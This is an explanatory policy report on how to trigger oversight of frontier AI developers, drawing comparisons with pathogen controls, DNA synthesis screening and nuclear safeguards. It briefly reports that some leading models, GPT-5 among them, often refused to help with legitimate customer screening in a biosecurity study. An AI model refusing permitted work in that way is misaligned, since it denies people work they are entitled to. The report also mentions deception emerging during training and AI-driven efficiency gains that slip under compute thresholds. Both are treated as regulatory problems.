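Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. His news release, carried by Targeted News Service, says it targets "the most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development. Hashim and colleagues describe a licensing system that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. They think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A law would at least replace the administration's unspecified criteria with a written trigger.

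The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes the draft's subject as frontier AI and gives no numerical threshold. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the resources used to develop them.

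The descriptions of both bills focus on what a developer builds rather than its nationality, but the bills' duties would affect foreign developers in different ways. A licence for release can work for a foreign company that wants American customers, because the government can keep an unlicensed model off the American market. The SAFE AI Act's checks on internal use would be hardest to apply to laboratories abroad, whatever triggers them, because evaluators have to enter the building and a foreign government may not let them.

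### Tested ability and the case for a first filter

Europe comes closest to a trigger based on tested ability, because the Commission can use test results when it designates a model. No American state uses a test score to decide which developers its frontier law covers.

One obstacle is that a model's score depends on how it is tested. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the same model reliably does better on many tasks if it has more time to think. A rule would therefore have to specify how much computing power the model may use on each question. It would also have to specify which software tools are allowed, since a model that can run code or search the web may succeed where the same model alone would fail. Otherwise, a developer who wanted to stay below the passing score could test with little time and few tools.

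Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive, may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Researchers disagree about which results should cause alarm. Oversight is meant partly to settle such questions, so it would be odd if they had to be answered before a developer could be covered.

A compute threshold avoids most of this trouble at the start, because the regulator can exclude nearly all developers without running tests. A university that trains a model with 10^22 operations does not have to prove that the model can't design a virus. The Institute for Law & AI called compute "an excellent initial filter" in its comments on the draft California report, and recommended capability tests as a complement. It suggested judging a definition by how well it tracks risk, resists evasion, gives clear answers and adapts to change.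 Compute gives fairly clear answers but tracks risk only loosely. Direct tests should track risk better, if regulators can agree on how to run them.

The FRONTIER Act's rules depend on compute, money and capability. Compute and money determine which developers must have a safety framework. The framework must set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the developer must consider how its results compare with them when deciding whether to release a model or use it internally. Capability matters a great deal, but only for developers that already meet the compute and money criteria, and those developers choose the thresholds themselves. The SAFE AI Act would have the government set the safety standards instead.

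A compute filter works only while large training runs and dangerous abilities correlate. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) argues that definitions based on compute may not last, because new designs make training more efficient. It lists test results, revenue, number of users, uses and parameters as other possible measures. All of these except test results are also proxies, and the number of parameters doesn't reflect how long the developer trained the model.

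### How many models will pass the thresholds?

Kumar and Manning tried to forecast this in April 2025. They used a database of notable models from the research group Epoch AI, and fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They projected the world's total computing for AI. One analysis put its growth at 3.4-fold a year, while past training runs suggested 6.3-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which produced 4.1-fold.
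2. They assumed that 40% of this computing would go into training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go into experiments and running finished models.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the historical pattern. In 2023, about 90% of it went into models within a factor of ten of the largest.

They then counted the models above each threshold, varying their assumptions to get a range.

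| Threshold | Estimated number in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Later evidence is too vague to test the forecast. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment wrote that, by outside estimates, only a few models exceeded 10^26. KPMG, writing after Illinois had passed its law, also thought only a few companies and models might meet the states' thresholds, but it was considering revenue as well as compute. If the number of models grew steadily from 2 in April 2025 to the forecast 81 at the end of 2028, there would be about ten by December 2026. "A few" is perhaps lower than that, but it hardly refutes the forecast.

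The forecast could overstate or understate regulators' workload. Epoch's database includes only notable models, so it misses some obscure ones, but it also includes models that neither American nor European rules would reach because companies offer them only elsewhere. One developer may also have several models above a threshold, so eighty-one models might come from only fifteen or twenty companies. A state office could manage that many if it mainly had to read reports, but testing every model before release would take far more staff.

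Kumar and Manning also considered a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. That is a much steadier workload, but the rule would exempt models of a given size once much larger ones had been trained, even though this would not make the smaller models safer. A developer might also struggle to tell whether its model was covered, because a rival may keep the size of its largest run secret.

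### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan defend entity triggers by comparing AI companies to banks. A regulator can approve a drug largely on its properties, because a pill rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, because a model's safety depends heavily on how its developer monitors, protects and updates it.

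Some dangers of AI development do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a company's secret training method and build its own powerful model. An unvetted employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A company might combine a very capable model that knows little biology with a weaker one that knows how to make pathogens, creating a risk that neither poses alone.

Automated research also creates a problem for compute thresholds. Suppose a company uses a model above the threshold to find a much more efficient training method, then trains an equally powerful model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the second model counts because of its origins, and what to do about a third model that the second one helps design. An entity trigger avoids these questions because the company is under oversight either way.

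Much of this argument is about which duties a law should impose, rather than what should trigger them. A law can use the size of a model as its trigger and still require the company to vet its staff and guard its secrets. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that option, and the FRONTIER Act partly adopts it by requiring large developers' frameworks to cover internal governance and the security of model weights. The theft and sabotage examples support broad duties, but they don't show that spending is a better trigger than compute. The automated research example does, because the company's newest model in that example never reaches the compute threshold.

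A spending trigger can also miss a small but capable developer. SB 3261, a proposed Illinois bill on frontier AI, contains a finding by the state's General Assembly that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. Spending can be hard to measure too. A developer may get computing power from an investor at a discount, or pay for it in shares, and an accountant would have to decide what it was worth. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording counts only research that aims at models with abilities comparable to "typical human cognition", and companies could argue for years about whether their research qualifies.

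Politicians also like money tests because such tests protect small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the July bill, said it focused on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Ball and Ramakrishnan also want to protect small companies.

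SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use money only to sort developers that have already passed the compute threshold. A company that spent $10 billion a year on AI and kept every model just below 10^26 operations would have no duties under either. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would cover it from the first year. Lawmakers could cover both this company and a low-spending developer with one very large model by applying the law to anyone who passes either the spending or the compute threshold, but this would mean overseeing more developers whose work is harmless.

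## What do pathogen controls and DNA screening show?

For about three decades, biosecurity officials have been choosing whether to base controls on the person or the material, and they have mostly used both. The US government licenses laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens and vets each person who could get access to them. Companies that make DNA to order are supposed to check every customer, and to check much more closely if the order looks dangerous. In both systems, the pathogen or DNA triggers most of the scrutiny, and nationality is one of several facts considered about the person who wants it.

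### The select agent programme

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the US government considers a severe threat to people, animals or plants. They include anthrax, Ebola virus, foot-and-mouth virus and ricin. Any university, company or public laboratory that wants to keep, use or transfer one must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run. The applicant lists the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access, and officials inspect the site before they approve it. According to the program's 2024 annual report, 230 institutions were registered at the end of that year.

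eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* requires each person, even in a registered laboratory, to get separate approval before they can possess an agent or be in a position to take one. This would include a cleaner with a key to the freezer. The FBI searches its records on the applicant, and an approval lasts for three years at most. Americans go through the same check as everyone else, which is a large difference from the rules on deemed exports.

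The FBI is looking for "restricted persons", whom the law bars outright. U.S. Code's *18 USC 175b* sets out nine categories:

- people under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison
- people with a conviction for such a crime
- fugitives from justice
- unlawful users of controlled drugs
- foreigners who are in the United States illegally
- people with a formal finding of mental incapacity or a past committal to a mental institution
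- nationals of a country that the State Department has designated as a sponsor of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents of the United States, and anyone who acts for the government of such a country
- people with a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces
- members of terrorist organisations and people who act for them

The nationality bar is narrow. The State Department's list has long included Iran and North Korea but not China or Russia, so a Chinese scientist on a work visa can get approval to handle plague bacteria. An Iranian scientist on the same visa cannot, but could with a green card. The statute does not explain the exception for permanent residents, but one plausible reason is that they have already passed immigration checks and usually have a longer American record for the FBI to search.

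The bar also treats dual citizens differently than the ordinary export rules do. Those rules would count only the Canadian citizenship of the Iranian-born engineer from the earlier example. The select agent statute has no such provision, so on a literal reading, the engineer could not get access while on a work visa if Iran still considered them a national.

The ban on anyone who acts for a terrorism-sponsoring government applies regardless of citizenship, so it would cover an American working for North Korea. Congress added it after 2001; the original bar, from that year, covered only nationals of such countries. Officials can also refuse someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of being an agent of any foreign power. They can therefore turn away a Chinese, Russian or American applicant if they have evidence about that person.

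Few people fail the check. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. During the year the programme refused 18 people and granted 4,210 approvals, a figure that includes renewals and counts some people more than once. Of the 18, seven were in the country illegally, six had convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one fell under the mental health category. The programme refused no one for being a national of a state that sponsors terrorism. Four people appealed, and all lost. Refusals ranged from 10 to 30 a year between 2015 and 2023.

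It is hard to tell why nobody was refused under the nationality bar in 2024. A laboratory that knows the rule has no reason to put forward an Iranian on a work visa, so the bar may keep people out without producing any refusals. There may also have been nobody to keep out. Either way, officials based nearly all their refusals on facts about individuals, such as a conviction, which they could find only because everyone had to apply.

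Two other features of the programme are relevant to AI. Registered laboratories need permission before starting certain experiments, such as making an agent resistant to a drug that doctors would use against it. In 2024 the programme received two requests, both for work on botulinum toxin, and approved them. The programme also requires a hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample to report the finding and what it did with the sample, even if it is not registered to keep such agents. Registered and unregistered laboratories made 1,484 such reports in 2024.

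*Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes scientists' concern that the programme's rules would hinder research on vaccines and treatments and so leave the public more exposed to an attack. Morse counted more than 400 registered facilities at the end of 2012, and by 2024 there were 230. The rules may have driven some laboratories away, but officials had also shortened the list of agents in 2012, so the fall is weak evidence that the rules harmed research.

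### Larry Wayne Harris and the anthrax letters

The programme exists largely because of two cases, and in both of them the suspect was American.

In May 1995, Larry Wayne Harris of Lancaster, Ohio, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a repository that supplies microbes to scientists. Harris had some training in microbiology and ties to the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group. The repository sold only to established laboratories, so Harris faxed it false documents that made his home look like one. When he telephoned to complain about the delay, what he said about his plans made the staff suspicious. The repository shipped the vials, but the staff told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, about Harris. Police later found the vials unopened in his car's glove compartment.

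No federal law restricted who could possess plague bacteria, so prosecutors charged Harris with fraud over the false documents. According to the Washington Post's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*, he pleaded guilty to one count and got 18 months' probation. The bacteria had lost much of their potency.

Today's rules would probably have stopped Harris because of what he ordered, whereas a nationality bar would not have. The repository would have needed official permission to send the vials, and Harris would have had to register his house as a laboratory, let inspectors in and pass an FBI check. His ties to the Aryan Nations might also have given officials grounds to refuse him, since they can reject anyone an agency reasonably suspects of knowing involvement with a violent organisation.

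Congress responded in 1996 with a law on transfers of select agents. From April 1997, laboratories had to register with the CDC if they shipped or received a select agent, but not if they only kept existing stock. This gap became obvious in autumn 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and two senators. The letters made 22 people ill, five of whom died, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories had the Ames strain, the type of anthrax in the letters. Morse writes that the CDC's list was probably incomplete because it left out laboratories that had not moved any anthrax since 1997. Congress created the restricted person categories in October 2001, and in 2002 it required laboratories to register if they possessed a select agent.

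The FBI concluded in 2008 that Bruce Ivins, a US Army microbiologist, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins killed himself that July as the bureau was preparing charges, as CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011) recounts, so no court tested the case. A National Research Council committee later reviewed the laboratory work and found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The committee considered the scientific evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusion but less definitive than investigators had said, the Associated Press (2011) reported.

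If the FBI was right, the attacker was an American government scientist whose job gave him access to anthrax. Checking his nationality would not have identified him as a risk, nor would checking that he belonged to a genuine institution with a good reason to hold the bacteria. A criminal records search helps only if the person already has a record. Laboratories with the most dangerous agents must now also assess whether staff remain suitable after they are hired, which at least gives colleagues a chance to notice a change.

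A system that vetted only foreigners would have missed both of the incidents that led Congress to act. But two cases are not enough to show that foreign nationals are safe. Nobody knows how many people the nationality bar has deterred, and a foreign government might place a scientist in an American laboratory without anyone finding out.

### The steps of DNA screening

A scientist who needs a gene can send its sequence, a string of letters, to a company that makes the DNA and posts it. Most customers want it for ordinary research, including work on vaccines. The danger is that some viruses can be rebuilt from DNA without a natural sample, as researchers showed with poliovirus in 2002. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how a few companies had by then begun to check their orders voluntarily.

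Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, compared four policies from 2024: a US government framework, British government guidance, an industry protocol and an international standard. They found broad agreement on how a company should handle an order:

1. **Identity.** The company establishes who every customer is, whatever they order. It collects a name, organisation, address and contact details, and should compare the name with government watchlists.
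2. **Sequence.** Software compares every order with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. Most customers order nothing that matches, and they hear no more about it.
3. **Legitimacy.** If the order contains a sequence of concern, meaning a stretch of DNA or RNA that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen or toxin, the company looks into the customer's institution and past research.
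4. **Intended use.** The company finds out what the customer wants that particular sequence for, and whether the answer fits the customer's work.

The company then ships the order, asks for more documents or refuses. It may also report the customer to the authorities, and it should keep records for several years.

DNA companies are supposed to identify every customer, and a customer from the United States who orders part of a dangerous virus gets the same follow-up questions as one from China. By contrast, the 2024 proposal for cloud companies would not have required identity checks for most Americans.

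Intended use is harder to check than identity. Companies told the organisers of one screening project that customers often write only "research purposes". Even when a customer gives a full answer, the person reading it may be unable to judge it, because an expert on one pathogen may know nothing about another. Many companies would therefore rather rely on a signature from the customer's biosafety officer, who oversees dangerous work at the institution. Resellers complicate screening, as they do in cloud computing, because the manufacturer may never learn who will use the DNA. The industry protocol allows members to sell regulated sequences to a reseller only if the reseller identifies the end user and shows that the user meets the same requirements.

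The sequence check is less objective than it sounds, because somebody has to decide which sequences are dangerous. In 2004, for example, Congress made it a crime, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, to make the smallpox virus without permission, and defined the virus to include anything with more than 85% of its gene sequence. Epstein and colleagues note that this arguably included vaccinia, the related virus that doctors use as the smallpox vaccine. In 2006, government advisers recommended repealing the provision.

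Officials later tried two ways of defining which sequences to screen for. American guidance in 2010 and 2023 covered any sequence found only in a regulated organism. That rule is easy to apply, but it flags many harmless genes, because an anthrax bacterium also needs genes for ordinary tasks such as digesting sugar. The US framework of September 2024 covered only genes known to contribute to disease or toxicity. This produces fewer false alarms but requires knowing what each gene does, which scientists often don't. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, an industry and research group, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, but no government has yet issued a standard that detailed.

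### Country, affiliation and thin records

A customer's country affects DNA screening mainly through sanctions and export controls. The sanctions check covers the person and the institution, and some universities in China, Russia and Iran appear on the US government's combined list. Export controls depend on where the DNA is going and what it contains. A company may need a licence to send certain genetic material abroad, and the deemed export rule can also apply.

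Watchlists are awkward to use. Most countries have no sanctions list of their own, and shared names and transliteration from other alphabets create false matches. An institution may be on the American list but not the European one, so two honest companies can reach opposite decisions about the same customer.

A customer's affiliation influences screening more than their country does. Every company that Carter and colleagues consulted considered whether the customer belonged to a genuine institution, and all four policies recommend doing so. This is a sensible check against someone like Harris but a poor one against someone like Ivins. Berman (2026) warns in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* that a malicious customer may work inside a legitimate institution.

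Customer screening also creates difficulties for honest scientists at little-known institutions. Companies told Carter and colleagues that in some African countries south of the Sahara, even scientists at long-standing universities commonly write from private email accounts. A start-up that has not announced its work may have no publications, and a laboratory technician may never have appeared on a website. Screening doesn't bar any of these people, but they can expect more questions and longer waits.

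The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit group in Geneva, wrote standard forms for DNA companies. Its early draft required any established institution ordering a sequence of concern to provide a biosafety officer's approval. Reviewers pointed out that some highly reputable laboratories, including ones with funding from the Institut Pasteur, have no formal approval process. IBBIS now lets companies accept at least two other signs of legitimacy instead, such as legal registration and evidence of biosafety training.

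Carter and colleagues, two of whom work at IBBIS, want to extend this approach. Companies would have to establish the same things about every customer, but the evidence they accept could vary by country. A researcher could show a government licence in a country that issues them, and other evidence elsewhere. This seems fairer than a single list of documents, though it relies more on the judgement of sales staff who may never have dealt with a laboratory in the customer's country.

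### A test of AI-assisted customer checks

Investigating the customer behind a flagged order costs an estimated £73, compared with 53 pence to screen the sequence, according to figures cited in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026). Someone has to search for the customer's publications, confirm that they still work where they say they do, and look through sanctions lists. Acelas and colleagues tested whether AI models could do these checks.

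A study of DNA screening paired profiles of 41 real researchers with imaginary orders for sequences of concern. Twelve of the researchers worked in China, 13 in the United States, Europe or Australia, and 16 elsewhere. Most had worked with such sequences before, but seven had not, so a careful screener should have noticed the mismatch between their experience and the order. Another seven worked at institutions on the US sanctions list.

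Five models had to confirm each customer's affiliation, institution type and email ownership, check for sanctions, and find relevant past work. Each model did this once with web search alone and once with web search plus the sanctions list and scientific databases. Two of the study's coauthors, both experienced in customer screening, did the same tasks by hand.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the extra tools performed best, making the right decision about whether to raise a concern 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the humans. Using the model cut the cost of a check from $14.04 to $1.18 and the average time from 15.6 minutes to 2.5. Nearly all of the $1.18 paid for a person to read the model's report and decide what to do, and the model's own searches cost about 10 cents.

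The evidence for the saving is more convincing than the comparison of accuracy. With only 41 profiles, the study could not reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 percentage points. The lead author judged whether answers were correct knowing who had given them. The researchers also put much more effort into refining the models' instructions than into training the two humans. However, the models were at least a year old by December 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

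A more serious limitation is that all 41 customers had a public record, because the researchers had found them through publications, patents or news reports. The study therefore left out the technicians, students and secretive start-ups who are hardest to check, and its main test did not include customers who were trying to deceive anyone. Acelas and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend that a human decide whether to ship. They also suggest that relying on public records could disadvantage researchers in poorer countries. A cheap check may help those researchers a little if companies spend the savings on telephoning people the software could not verify.

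The team had to exclude several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, because they frequently refused to help with the screening on biosecurity grounds.

### How many companies have to screen?

Screening is voluntary for most DNA companies, and in repeated tests, some have shipped sequences they should have stopped. A buyer refused by one company can go to another. Berman regards this as a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least regulated country.

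*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, disputes this. Its authors work at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, and they helped build a model of what happens as more companies screen orders. The model follows an imaginary attacker through a chain of events, each with its own probability. The attacker may give up or be arrested before ordering anything. Otherwise, the attacker chooses a company, which may not screen orders or may screen them and fail to recognise this one. An attacker who fails can try again unless the police step in.

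Protection in this model barely improves as coverage rises from 10% to 20% of companies, but it improves steeply once coverage passes 50 to 60%. IFP recommends a target of 80%, which it describes as a goal rather than a threshold for sudden change.

A much simpler calculation explains the shape of the curve. Let *c* be the share of companies that screen, *e* the share of dangerous orders those companies recognise, and *n* the number of companies an attacker tries at random. Screening stops the attacker only if it works at every company they try, so the chance of stopping them is (*c* × *e*)^*n*. The table uses *e* = 90% and leaves out deterrence and arrests.

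| Companies that screen | Chance of stopping one attempt | Chance of stopping three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 45% | 9% |
| 80% | 72% | 37% |
| 100% | 90% | 73% |

Raising coverage from 20% to 50% adds about 9 percentage points of protection against a buyer who tries three times, and raising it from 50% to 80% adds 28. Arrests would improve all of these figures, because a buyer whom police arrest after the first refusal can't try again.

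The result depends on the attacker not knowing which companies screen. If the attacker can find one that doesn't, high coverage elsewhere gives little protection, and Berman's weakest link is the better description. IFP therefore opposes publishing lists of companies that screen. That conflicts with an obvious way to enforce the rules, which is to tell scientists where they may buy. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security maintained such a list so that researchers with federal grants could follow the American framework.

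IFP supports its case with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, whereas someone who wants to start a pandemic may need to succeed only once. This is consistent with IFP's own model, in which low coverage achieves almost nothing.

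The steep rise is plausible because it follows from allowing repeated attempts. The exact position of the bend is less certain. IFP describes the method but shares the model only on request, and nobody can check its probabilities against real attacks because there is no known case of anyone building a biological weapon from synthetic DNA.

Coverage also depends on China. IFP counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, of which 33% are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. American and European laws that bound only local companies would cover 36%, well below the steep part of the curve. Including Chinese companies would raise coverage to 69%. Barring Chinese customers from American companies would not extend coverage to any Chinese company.

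### The law in 2026

No country explicitly required DNA companies to screen their customers as of July 2026, according to Acelas and colleagues. Companies can already be prosecuted for supplying certain regulated sequences to someone without authorisation, and they must obey sanctions and export controls. These laws do not require companies to check their orders, though a company that never does may break them without noticing.

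The United States came close to a general screening requirement through research grants. Biden's Executive Order 14110, which also set the compute thresholds for AI models, led to a September 2024 framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that said they screened, starting in April 2025. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework by August and to produce a plan by November for extending screening beyond federally funded research. In June 2026, Epstein and colleagues reported that neither document had appeared and that researchers were unsure which guidance still applied.

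Even the unfinished framework had some effect abroad. IFP spoke to a German company that had bought better screening software because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American grants.

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which senators introduced in January 2026, would go much further. Every company that sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the United States would have to screen orders for sequences of concern and verify the customers who order them. So would companies that sell benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory print its own DNA. The Commerce Department would have to publish a list of the sequences, which would settle what to screen for, a question that has troubled the industry for 20 years. The duty depends on selling in the United States, so a company in Shenzhen with American customers would be covered.

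The European Commission proposed similar duties in its Biotech Act of December 2025, which was still a draft in mid-2026. Companies would have to assess whether a customer has a legitimate need for a "biotechnology product of concern", a term that covers both dangerous sequences and benchtop machines. Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024 and has named mandatory screening as a priority. New Zealand's government has introduced legislation. British researchers estimated that a mandate would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, mostly by making a pandemic less likely, though any such estimate depends on a guess about how likely a pandemic is.

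### What carries over to AI

Biosecurity officials first decide which cases deserve attention based on the dangerous item involved, and then look closely at the people. Nationality is one part of that closer look, alongside criminal records, affiliation and links to foreign governments. The broadest lesson for AI is the order of these checks, since an AI law could also begin checking people once a model reached some level of concern.

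In 1997, officials oversaw laboratories that shipped select agents but not those that only kept them, and an AI law could easily repeat this mistake. If the law applied only when a developer released a model, it would not cover a dangerous model used inside the company. This is a good reason for the SAFE AI Act's draft to cover internal use. Hospitals must report an agent they find by accident, and a similar duty would suit AI developers, who may discover a dangerous ability they never intended to create.

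DNA screening and AI oversight could share some of their checks. Sentinel Bio is supporting work on a credential that would let biologists prove their legitimacy once, then use the credential with several DNA companies and with AI services that offer sensitive biological tools. This would spare honest researchers repeated checks, although those with limited track records would still have to pass the first one.

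A DNA company can compare the whole ordered sequence with known pathogens and refuse the order before making anything. A cloud company that rents out chips for a training run has no equivalent check. It can see how much computing the customer uses, but even the customer may not know what the model will be able to do. Nothing available before training, including the compute estimate, describes the finished model as precisely as a sequence describes a piece of DNA.

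A list of named dangers is also harder to write for AI than for pathogens. Doctors know what anthrax does, and its effects change little from year to year. Each new AI model is different from the last, so officials would have to list dangerous abilities and test every model for them. Biologists still disagree about which genes belong on their list, even though they can read the sequences.

The closest parallel to a training run is probably a restricted experiment, which needs permission because of what it might produce. Officials can judge a request for permission because the scientist is trying to give a particular organism a particular trait. The developer of a general-purpose model is usually trying to make it more capable in general, and the model may become able to help design viruses as a by-product.

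The comparison with pathogens is also weaker because a model's weights can be copied. The repository had to post the vials to Harris, and the police could take them back. Someone who steals a model's weights leaves the original in place and may have made more copies by the time anyone notices the theft.

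## What do nuclear safeguards show?

Nuclear inspectors look first at the country, whereas biosecurity officials look first at the pathogen or the DNA and then at the person who wants it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes, and only one has to open all its civilian nuclear work to inspection. Within that class, the kind and amount of nuclear material determine how closely inspectors watch. The system therefore applies a nationality trigger first and a capability trigger second, although nationality here means a state's legal status, not a person's citizenship or a company's location.

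### The treaty's two classes

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five members that qualify are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and each must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

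The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets out the standard terms of these agreements. They cover all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere, regardless of who owns the plant. If a French company ran a fuel factory in Brazil, Brazil's agreement would cover it, but the treaty would not require inspection of the same company's factory in France.

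This trigger is easy to apply, because everyone knows which countries had tested a bomb by the end of 1966. It is also permanent. India exploded its first device in 1974, seven years too late to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. South Africa built several bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons.

### Kinds and amounts of material

In states without nuclear weapons, inspectors aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material in time for other governments to react. A significant quantity is the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It allows for material lost in manufacturing, so it is not the minimum needed for an explosion. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists the amounts and the estimated time a state would need to turn each material into metal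 parts for a bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium oxide and other pure compounds | 8 kg | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |
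| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3 to 12 months |

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, most reactor fuel is 3 to 5%, and highly enriched uranium is at least 20%.

The times in the table assume that the state has already built the necessary workshops and tested everything except the nuclear parts, so inspectors don't have to guess how skilled its engineers are. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time available for detection should roughly match the conversion time, so plutonium metal needs much more frequent checks than reactor fuel. Inspectors may allow more time for detection in a state where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear work.

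The IAEA's standard terms limit routine inspections using another unit, the effective kilogram. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For uranium with an enrichment of at least 1%, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment:

- 100 kg at 90% enrichment: 100 × 0.9² = 81 effective kilograms
- 100 kg at 4% enrichment: 100 × 0.04² = 0.16 effective kilograms

A site with no more than five effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year. A reactor can get up to 50 inspector-days a year, and a plant that handles plutonium can get many more. Oversight becomes stricter as the material becomes more dangerous. The compute threshold in California's SB 53 is cruder, since developers with similar revenues have the same duties whether their models are just above 10^26 operations or a hundred times larger.

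### Exemptions for small holdings

A state can ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of material from safeguards, up to national totals such as one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium. The plutonium limit is an eighth of a significant quantity, while the natural uranium limit is a full significant quantity. The higher limit is less risky than this comparison suggests, because natural uranium can't be used in a bomb until someone enriches it or uses it in a reactor to make plutonium. Tiny amounts inside instruments can also be exempt. If the owner wants to store or process exempt material together with safeguarded material, safeguards apply to it again.

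Countries with almost no nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most safeguards procedures. The original 1974 version did not require a state to give the IAEA an initial list of its material or admit inspectors, so the agency had little means of checking that the state still qualified. The IAEA's Board of Governors recognised this as a weakness in 2005. The revised protocol requires an initial list and allows inspections, and states that have a nuclear facility or have decided to build one are not eligible for it.

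The IAEA could not impose the new version because each state had to agree to it. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* counts 69 countries with amended protocols in force by September 2021, 16 years after the Board's decision. Saudi Arabia kept the original version until the end of 2024, while it was building a research reactor.

An AI law that exempts small developers could have the same problem. If a developer below the compute threshold never has to report anything, officials have to trust its own assessment that it is below the threshold. A short annual declaration and a right to check it would be a small burden.

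### A material balance

Most safeguards work is bookkeeping. The operator of a plant counts its nuclear material, usually once a year, and compares the result with what the records say should be there. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Imagine a factory that makes reactor fuel from plutonium. It starts the year with 60 kg, receives 400 kg and ships 400 kg. At the end of the year, the staff measure 57 kg:

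MUF = (60 + 400 − 400) − 57 = 3 kg

The missing 3 kg may not have been stolen, since plutonium powder sticks to pipes and scales are imprecise. The IAEA expects a plutonium fuel factory's material balance to have a standard error of about 0.5%, a figure that dates from the 1970s. That is 2 kg for the 400 kg that passed through. The missing 3 kg is 1.5 times the standard error, which is a little high but could easily be a measurement error.

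To meet the inspection goal for the factory, inspectors must be able to conclude that nobody diverted 8 kg or more of plutonium between one annual stocktake and the next, and that nobody secretly produced or separated plutonium there. They must also be able to rule out the removal of 8 kg all at once during the calendar year. An annual stocktake is not enough to rule this out, because plutonium oxide can be made into bomb parts within three weeks. Inspectors therefore need to visit between stocktakes, and they also rely on cameras and seals.

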